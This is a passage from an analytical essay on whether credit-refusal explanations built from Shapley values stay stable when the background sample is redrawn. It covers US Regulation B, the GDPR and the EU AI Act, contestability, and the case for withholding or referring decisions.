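Here $f$ is the log odds of default, and $E_k$ is the contribution of feature $k$, which is its Shapley value with $x^A$ as the only background case. This version is called Baseline Shapley. With ten features, it uses 1,024 model outputs and no random sampling, so every run gives the same answer.

Nair and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on simulated credit-card data, with a neural network that refuses anyone whose risk is above 0.25. The reference point was a favourable profile with a risk of 0.016. Because several features measured nearly the same thing, the researchers combined the ten features into five groups and computed a contribution for each.

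| Group of features | Applicant with a risk of 0.294 | Applicant with a risk of 0.858 |
|---|---|---|
| Age of credit history | 1.925 | 1.785 |
| Credit inquiries | 1.173 | 0 |
| Balances | 0.126 | −0.328 |
| Use of credit limits | 0.018 | −0.018 |
| Overdue accounts | 0 | 4.476 |

For the lower-risk applicant, Nair and colleagues give the age of the credit history and the number of inquiries as reasons. For the other applicant, the main reason is overdue accounts, followed by the age of the credit history. Without the grouping, three of that applicant's top four features would have been different measures of overdue debt, so most of the letter would have covered one problem.

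In this example, the applicant with a risk of 0.294 is only 0.22 above the threshold in log odds but 3.24 above the reference point, so the contributions explain a gap nearly fifteen times as large as the one that led to the refusal. Nair and colleagues chose this reference point only as an illustration, and their method works with any other. They also discuss using the nearest point on the decision boundary, but note that it would differ for each applicant and might be hard to explain to customers.

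### When another run would change the letter

A lender that uses a random background sample instead of a single reference point can get different contributions each time, but many of these changes would not affect which reasons the applicant receives. The letter doesn't have to give the size of each contribution. If it lists four reasons, the first and fourth can change places and the applicant still receives the same four. Two measures of overdue debt can also change places if the letter describes both as "overdue accounts". The applicant receives a different reason only when the fourth and fifth reasons change places, or when a contribution changes sign and no longer counts against the applicant.

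The stability of the letter therefore depends heavily on how many reasons it gives. Suppose the contributions for the applicant with a risk of 0.294 were target attributions that the lender estimated from random samples, with a standard error of 0.1 for the difference between any two groups. Inquiries contribute more than balances by over ten standard errors, so a letter with two reasons would practically never change. Balances contribute more than the use of credit limits by only about one standard error, so a letter with three reasons would give the wrong third reason about 14% of the time. Regulation B lets the lender stop after two reasons, and the third accounts for only 4% of the difference.

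Adding a reason to the list can occasionally produce a stable one. Applicant 187 in German Credit had no stable reason among the top three, but savings never ranked below fourth, so a list of four would always have included it. The other five features that had appeared in the top three each dropped out of the top four at least once.

Applicants could notice that the reasons have changed if the lender computes them more than once. The CFPB's manual allows a lender to give the reasons orally, as long as it tells the applicant that they can have them in writing. If the software draws a new background sample for the letter, the letter may list different reasons from those given by phone. Saving the explanation when the lender makes the decision would prevent this, but the saved reasons could still be wrong.

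### What Regulation B implies about unstable reasons

The best legal argument for stability is that the reasons must be accurate. If one run omits a factor that clearly belongs among the main reasons, a letter based on that run arguably leaves out a principal reason. Reasons that change completely between runs also can't all be substantially similar to the results of one official method. This argument is much weaker when the fourth and fifth factors are nearly tied, because Regulation B doesn't define how much a factor must contribute to be a principal reason.

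Even if the argument succeeds, it applies only to the letter explaining a credit refusal. The official comments don't make the credit decision depend on whether its explanation is stable. A lender could respond to an unstable explanation by using a larger background sample, which would improve the letter without holding back any decision.

The comments also create difficulties for lenders that adopt one of the stability rules voluntarily. A lender that withholds a refusal still has to notify the applicant within 30 days of having all the information it normally considers. Asking for more documents only because the explanation is unstable probably wouldn't extend that deadline. The lender also couldn't refuse the application as incomplete if it already had enough data to decide.

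Referring a case to a person may not get rid of the unstable reasons either. When a score falls into a "gray band" between approval and refusal and a person then refuses the application, the lender must draw its reasons from both the score and the person's assessment. If the same rule applies to cases referred because of an unstable explanation, the lender would still have to work out which reasons came from the score.

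If the lender states only the stable reasons, it may instead omit a principal reason, which is not allowed. A factor that is in the top four in 70% of runs may well be a principal reason, but it would fail a four-of-five rule nearly half the time. If no reason passes, the lender could send a letter telling the applicant only of the right to ask for the reasons, but it would still have to supply them if asked.

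### Which measure of faithfulness suits a credit notice?

A perfectly stable letter can also fail to identify the reasons that matter most to the applicant. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* compares eight ways to measure whether an explanation matches a model's behaviour, and shows that they can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. It breaks each measure down into the comparisons the measure makes, how it evaluates the model's response to each one, and how it combines the results.

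Applied to the Wells Fargo procedure, this analysis gives a score for each possible letter $N$ with $k$ reasons:

$$\mathrm{Corr}_{D}\left(s(x)-s(x^{\setminus D}),\ \frac{|N\cap D|}{k}\right)$$

Here $D$ is a randomly chosen group of factors, and $s(x)-s(x^{\setminus D})$ is how much the applicant's log odds of default fall when those factors take the reference values. A letter scores well if the log odds fall most when $D$ contains many of the reasons the letter lists. With suitable probabilities for choosing $D$, the highest-scoring letter lists the factors with the largest Shapley values.

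Like Merrick and Taly, the paper favours comparing the applicant with accepted applicants, preferably ones close to the pass mark. One of the official methods makes almost the same comparison, which shows where the application fell short. The paper finds no equally clear answer on how to treat factors that interact.

In its example, a short credit history and heavy use of credit raise the log odds by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5.

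| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log odds if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A letter with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries, although correcting the credit history or credit use would help more. If the credit use figure in the applicant's file were wrong, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

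The example also shows that two of the measures can conflict. Comprehensiveness measures how far the risk falls when the stated reasons are corrected. Correcting late payments and inquiries lowers it by 5.5, but correcting late payments and a short credit history lowers it by 7, so the second pair looks better. Sufficiency measures how much of the risk remains when only the stated reasons are kept. The first pair looks better on this measure because it accounts for 5.5, while the second accounts for only 3.

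Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can also mislead. If either of two faults is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting just one changes nothing, so neither would appear to matter. The paper therefore doesn't recommend a single measure. A lender who uses Shapley values has to justify why the way they divide a joint effect should determine which reasons the applicant sees.

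The paper distinguishes choices about what an explanation should claim from errors in measuring it. Background noise is a measurement error that a larger sample reduces, while how to treat joint effects is a choice about the claim that no number of runs can settle. The choice and the error can interact. Credit history and credit use have exactly equal Shapley values, so with a random background, a letter with three reasons might name either one, depending on the draw.

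### The right to an explanation in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers many kinds of decision besides credit. Article 22 gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision that relies solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted Article 22 broadly in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling. As Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains, a credit score can itself be an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

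The 2025 ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, case C-203/22, dealt with what a company has to explain about an automated credit assessment. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of such an assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to Inventa's *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring*, an earlier court order had required Dun & Bradstreet to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, but it gave only limited explanations.

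The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision (CJEU, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The company must describe the procedure and principles so that people can understand which of their personal data it used (MLex, *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says*, 2025). If it believes this would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to an authority or court, which weighs the interests of both sides. The Court also suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

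The ruling doesn't mention Shapley values or repeated runs, and its requirements don't clearly imply a redraw test. Changing the background sample doesn't alter a description of which data the model used and how, or the result of rerunning the model with the applicant's data changed. A company could therefore give a stable explanation without stabilising its feature attributions.

If the company does give a ranked list of reasons, instability becomes a problem because someone who gets "savings" from one run and "loan amount" from another can't tell which to challenge. The case also concerned how to verify the information's accuracy. An authority could do so by running the explanation again, and if the reasons changed, the company would have to explain why its original list was accurate.

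### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions made using certain high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. People can ask the organisation that used the system for an explanation if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and must cover the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so it may add little for people whom the GDPR already protects.

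Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. Under *Article 113* of the amended EU AI Act, Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III will apply to credit scoring and similar systems only from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so its date did not change.

The postponement leaves a gap because Section 1 contains the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A lender might argue that nobody can use Article 86 until those rules apply. An applicant could reply that the legislators postponed specific sections and did not postpone this right. The text seems to favour the applicant, but the issue remains open.

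The phrase "main elements of the decision" in Article 86 resembles the "principal reasons" of US law, and an applicant could similarly argue that elements which change with the background sample are not the main ones. But Article 86 doesn't require a ranking, a set number of reasons or a particular method, so this argument has less support in the text than the one under Regulation B.

Article 86 matters more for the referral rule because it covers decisions based on a system's output, even if a person makes the final decision. If a lender refers a case because the explanation is unstable but shows the reviewer the model's score, the lender may still have to explain the score's role in the decision.

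## Should an unstable explanation stop a decision?

Even where no law requires stable reasons, a lender may owe them to the people it refuses. Supporters of a stability requirement can argue that reasons that depend on a random draw are unusable and arbitrary, and that a system shouldn't make decisions it can't explain. These are mostly good arguments for better explanations, but they rarely justify stopping the decision unless the explanation itself helps determine the outcome.

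### Using the reasons to challenge a refusal

One argument for delaying the decision is that refused applicants should be able to challenge the refusal or do better next time, and reasons that depend on a random draw are useless for both. On this view, the lender should wait until it has better reasons.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish contesting a decision, which aims to change a past decision, from recourse, which aims to change a future one. To contest a decision, a person needs information that gives them grounds for demanding its reversal. The information has to show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, but it doesn't have to prove the decision wrong.

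Unstable reasons can make it harder for applicants to find errors. Suppose applicant 187's file wrongly shows no savings. Savings ranked in the top three in three of five runs, so a letter that gives three reasons from one run has roughly a 60% chance of pointing the applicant to the mistake. But if the explanation were perfectly stable and always ranked savings fourth, the letter would never mention savings. To find errors reliably, the applicant needs to see the data the lender used, which doesn't depend on the background sample.

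Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that common explanation methods provide weak grounds for a challenge in any case. If an explanation suggests that asking for a larger loan would improve the chance of approval, the model is probably wrong about some similar applications, but it could still be right about this one. They identify three kinds of evidence that should lead a lender to reverse a decision by its own standards:

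- a wrong entry in the applicant's data, if correcting it would change the result
- relevant evidence that the model did not consider, such as a contract for a better-paid job
- disagreement among equally good models. If 30 of 100 such models would approve the applicant and 70 would refuse, at least 30 of them misjudge what the data warrant, whichever answer is right.

To contest a decision, an applicant needs a copy of the data, a way to submit further evidence, limited access to the model to try out corrected values, and a report of how far equally good models disagree. None of these requires feature attributions. Freiesleben and colleagues add that if a decision maker can't support such challenges, it may be questionable whether to automate the decision at all. So the premise that people must be able to contest decisions is sound, but stable attributions are neither necessary nor sufficient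 for a lender to meet that standard.

A stable explanation can also miss discrimination. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a rejected job applicant would have succeeded with one more year of experience, and would also have succeeded if he had been white. The extra year may count as the smaller change, but the fact about race gives him grounds for a challenge. A stable list of the top three features could leave race out every time. Combinations of characteristics matter too. A model might accept a white man but reject a woman who is not white with the same record, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different. With five protected characteristics, there are 31 combinations to check. Huang and Grote suggest letting people test a limited number of changes of their own choosing.

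Instability also gives the lender more control over what the applicant learns. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out that when an explanation highlights only a few features, the decision maker chooses which ones and may do so in its own interest. A lender with five different lists for the same refusal could send the one that is hardest to dispute. Fixing the procedure in advance and recording every run would prevent this without delaying the decision.

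Even a stable attribution doesn't show applicants which change would get them approved next time. Barocas and colleagues describe someone who raises their income by changing jobs, which also resets their length of employment, so the model may refuse them again. Reasons that depend on a random draw can still be useful in some cases. If two features are nearly tied, working on either one may help, so it matters little which one the letter lists. But applicant 187's existing credits ranked second in one run, although they usually contributed almost nothing. An applicant who spent a year closing accounts because of that run would probably have gained very little.

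### Do arbitrary reasons make a decision arbitrary?

Even if reasons that depend on a random draw are arbitrary, they don't make a lender's decision arbitrary. The model produces the score before the software explains it, so the decision doesn't depend on the stated reasons. The principle that lenders shouldn't treat people arbitrarily is therefore not a reason to stop a decision just because its explanation is unstable.

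Most research on arbitrariness in automated decisions concerns decisions that do vary. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained 100 models on different subsamples of COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants and reoffending. All 100 models agreed about one person but split evenly over another, whose prediction therefore depended on which model the developers happened to use. Cooper and colleagues measure this by self-consistency, the probability that two such models agree about a case:

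$$\mathrm{SC}=1-\frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}$$

Here $B$ is the number of models, of which $B_0$ predict one outcome and $B_1$ the other. The system withholds a prediction if its self-consistency is below a threshold, set to 0.75 in the main experiments. At that threshold, at least 87 of 101 models must agree for the system to give a prediction.

Changing only the background sample never changes the prediction, so the prediction's self-consistency is always 1. But the random choice of sample can have a large effect on the reasons given for the decision. For the FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, two runs disagree on the leading feature 42.9% of the time, and the feature's self-consistency averages 0.57.

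This difference matters because Cooper and colleagues can defend withholding predictions by appealing to accuracy. Variation between models is one source of prediction error. On Old Adult, a census dataset, their simpler system had an error rate of close to 40% on the predictions it withheld and 8% on those it issued, compared with 17% for a typical single model. Redrawing the background can't make a prediction wrong, so this defence doesn't apply to unstable explanations.

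An arbitrary decision may not wrong the applicant. A lender that refuses people because of a useless criterion loses good customers, but applicants don't normally have a right to a lender that pursues its profits efficiently. The harm is much more serious if many lenders use the same criterion and shut out the same people everywhere. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) also treats arbitrariness as a significant concern where people lack equivalent opportunities elsewhere.

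By this standard, independent redraws are a fairly small problem, because one lender's mistaken reasons are unlikely to recur at the next lender. But suppose many lenders bought their explanations from one supplier, which used the same saved background file for all of them. If the lenders also used the same model, an applicant could get the same mistaken reasons from each of them. The explanations would look more stable, and the mistake would be harder to notice.

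A randomly chosen reason may be false. If existing credits contributed almost nothing to a refusal, a letter that names them as a reason misinforms the applicant, whether the cause was an unlucky draw or a programming error. The lender should correct the letter, but that doesn't mean it should reconsider the refusal.

An objection to chance itself applies first to how lenders train their models. *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions* (Brunet, Anderson and Zemel, 2022) compared roughly equally good models on three datasets about credit and insurance. When each model accepted half the applicants, two models gave opposite decisions in 4% to 13% of cases. The explanations varied much more, even though every model used the same 100 background cases. Among models that differed only in the random seed used for training, two models disagreed on the top three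 features, or on the direction of their effects, in 36% to 51% of comparisons. A redraw test would detect none of this variation in decisions or explanations.

### Decisions that a system cannot account for

Stradiotti and colleagues argue that a model should abstain when it "cannot offer a satisfactory explanation" for its prediction. They point out that accurate and confident predictions can rest on the wrong features, because models sometimes learn shortcuts, which are patterns that work in the training data but have little to do with the question.

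This is a convincing reason to check explanations, but a redraw test is a poor way to find shortcuts. Suppose a credit model relies heavily on postcode, which has an attribution of 0.30, compared with 0.05 for the next feature. Another background sample would hardly ever change the leading feature, so the explanation would pass. Someone would have to read the explanation to notice the problem. Stradiotti and colleagues' system also checks whether an explanation is plausible, which may catch such cases. In their tests, stability alone was usually a weak guide to explanation quality.

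The argument also assumes that the system cannot explain its decision. An unstable explanation usually means only that the lender hasn't computed it precisely enough, and more computation can fix that. The argument is stronger for models with hundreds of features, where a precise explanation may take too much computation to be practical.

If explanations often change with the background sample, the lender should question its choice of model. Huang and Grote distinguish between contesting a single decision and justifying the use of a model for everyone it is applied to, and they consider the justification a task for experts. Frequent instability is a problem for that justification. A lender that finds it in most test cases should fix it before using the model.

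### Reasons to let the decision stand

The main argument against a stability requirement is that a decision's soundness depends on the model and the applicant's data, and redrawing the background sample changes neither. This is right as long as nobody uses the explanation to make the decision. But it doesn't excuse a lender who makes a sound decision and then sends the applicant a misleading letter about it.

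A related argument is that the applicant shouldn't have to wait, because the lender chose the small background sample and should be responsible for enlarging it. This is persuasive too, but a lender may not enlarge the sample unless it has to. A rule could require the lender to keep adding background cases until the reasons stop changing or it reaches a fixed limit, and then to state what remains uncertain. For most models, this would delay a refusal by minutes.

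Some rankings are also unstable because two features mattered about equally, which is useful to know. But features can change places without being nearly tied. Suppose the estimated difference between two features is 0.001. If its standard error is 0.002, the 95% interval runs from about −0.003 to 0.005, and the lender can reasonably call the features equal. If the standard error is 0.04, the interval runs from about −0.08 to 0.08, and one feature could matter far more than the other. The lender would then need a larger background sample to say anything useful about their order.

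The most practical objection to stopping a decision is the delay. Someone who qualifies for a mortgage could lose a house while a reviewer studies the reasons for what would have been an approval. Most decisions that a stability test stops are probably correct.

The delays may also affect some groups more than others. On Old Adult, the simpler system that Cooper and colleagues tested withheld predictions for men more often than for women. They say this is arguably better than giving one group less accurate and more arbitrary predictions. A lender that withholds decisions because of background noise can't use this defence unless it shows that those decisions are less accurate.

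### When the explanation changes the outcome

Redrawing the background sample can change a decision when a person or another program uses the attributions to make it. In the system by Stradiotti and colleagues, for example, the attributions affect a quality score that must reach a threshold before the system issues a prediction. A lender using this system and redrawing the background for each explanation could therefore issue a decision in one run and withhold it in another, for the same applicant and the same prediction.

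Suppose an applicant's score is on average 0.03 above the threshold, and redraws give it a standard deviation of 0.03. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the score falls below the threshold in

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{0.03}{0.03}\right)=\Phi(-1)\approx 16\%$$

of runs. Two runs lead to different outcomes about 27% of the time, so the self-consistency of the outcome is 0.73. This is below the 0.75 that Cooper and colleagues required, and here their reasoning does apply, because the variation affects what happens to the applicant. With 16 times as many background cases, the standard deviation would fall to about 0.0075 if the score varies in proportion to the attributions. The score would then fall below the threshold in about three runs out of 100,000.

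In such systems, the lender should test whether the outcome is stable rather than whether the ranking is. The discrimination check runs whenever age is in the top three, so a move between second and third doesn't affect it, though a test of the whole ranking would flag the move unnecessarily. But a change of 0.001 that moves age from third to fourth would cancel the check, and a test of the attributions' numerical values could miss such a small change.

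An unstable explanation can also affect a human reviewer. If a reviewer confirms a refusal because one run ranked existing credits second, the random draw of the background sample has influenced the decision. To find out how often this happens, the lender would have to give several reviewers the same case with explanations from different runs.

### Comparing the four rules with the alternatives

A lender could report a range of explanations, or use a model simple enough to explain without sampling, instead of adopting any of the four rules. Applicant 187's case shows how much the results would differ.

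| Approach | What applicant 187 would get |
|---|---|
| Withholding rule | No decision for now |
| Referral rule | A decision by a person |
| Stable-reasons rule | A refusal without reasons, since the stable core is empty |
| Downstream rule | A refusal, but other programs could not use the attributions |
| Range of explanations | A refusal that ranks savings between first and fourth, and the loan amount between first and sixth |
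| Simpler model | A decision by another model, with reasons that need no sampling |

The withholding rule is the hardest to defend because, by itself, it gives the applicant neither a decision nor better reasons. It could make sense as a last resort for refusals, if the lender has to give reasons and still can't determine them after a serious attempt. The arguments about usable reasons don't support withholding approvals.

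Referral helps if the reviewer has relevant information that the model lacks. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions if the decision maker makes the best possible use of it. Real reviewers don't use evidence that well, and Brunet and colleagues note that people's decisions and explanations can fluctuate arbitrarily too. A reviewer who sees only the same file as the model has no clear advantage over it. It would therefore make more sense to refer cases where the applicant offers new evidence than cases where the explanation is unstable.

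The stable-reasons rule fits the arguments better because it corrects what the lender tells the applicant and lets a sound decision stand. But it can omit real reasons merely because they are hard to rank. In an example from Barocas and colleagues, an applicant who learns only about income and debt may change jobs, unaware that length of employment also counts. The lender could reduce this problem by first using a larger background sample and then listing nearly tied features together.

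The downstream rule has the strongest case, because noise in the attributions can change what happens to an applicant. It needs an exception for steps that protect the applicant, such as the discrimination check, which the lender should carry out whenever the result is in doubt.

Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the distribution of explanations across several runs. This shows the noise and is useful to an auditor, but an applicant can't do much with the information that the loan amount ranked between first and sixth. Hwang and colleagues leave the question of how to communicate such variation to non-experts for future work.

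A range across runs can also make the lender's best estimate look less certain than it is. The attribution of applicant 187's loan amount varied by 0.070 over five runs. If the errors are normally distributed, that range suggests a standard deviation of about 0.030 for one run, but a standard error of about 0.013 for the mean of all five. The lender should reduce that uncertainty if it can, then report the mean with the uncertainty that remains.

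Using a simpler model would remove the problem. A linear scorecard, for example, can be explained using only the average of each feature, without a background sample. Brunet and colleagues cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument against relying on after-the-fact explanations of black-box models in high-stakes decisions.

Even so, the reasons may depend on which of several equally good scorecards the lender chose. Brunet and colleagues show that the coefficients of such models can vary more when features are strongly correlated. For two features with equal variance and a correlation of $\rho$, and without a penalty on large coefficients, the range of possible values is wider by a factor of

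$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}$$

than for uncorrelated features. At a correlation of 0.9, the range is 2.3 times as wide. If it includes zero, the same feature could count for an applicant in one scorecard and against them in another. The reasons would still pass every redraw test.

A simpler model may also be less accurate, and a lender can measure the difference before choosing. If both models are wrong in 8% of cases, there is little reason to keep the one that is harder to explain. If the simpler model is wrong in 9%, it makes 100 more mistakes in every 10,000 decisions. Those mistakes are hard to justify if a few more minutes of computation per refusal would make most of the complex model's explanations stable too.
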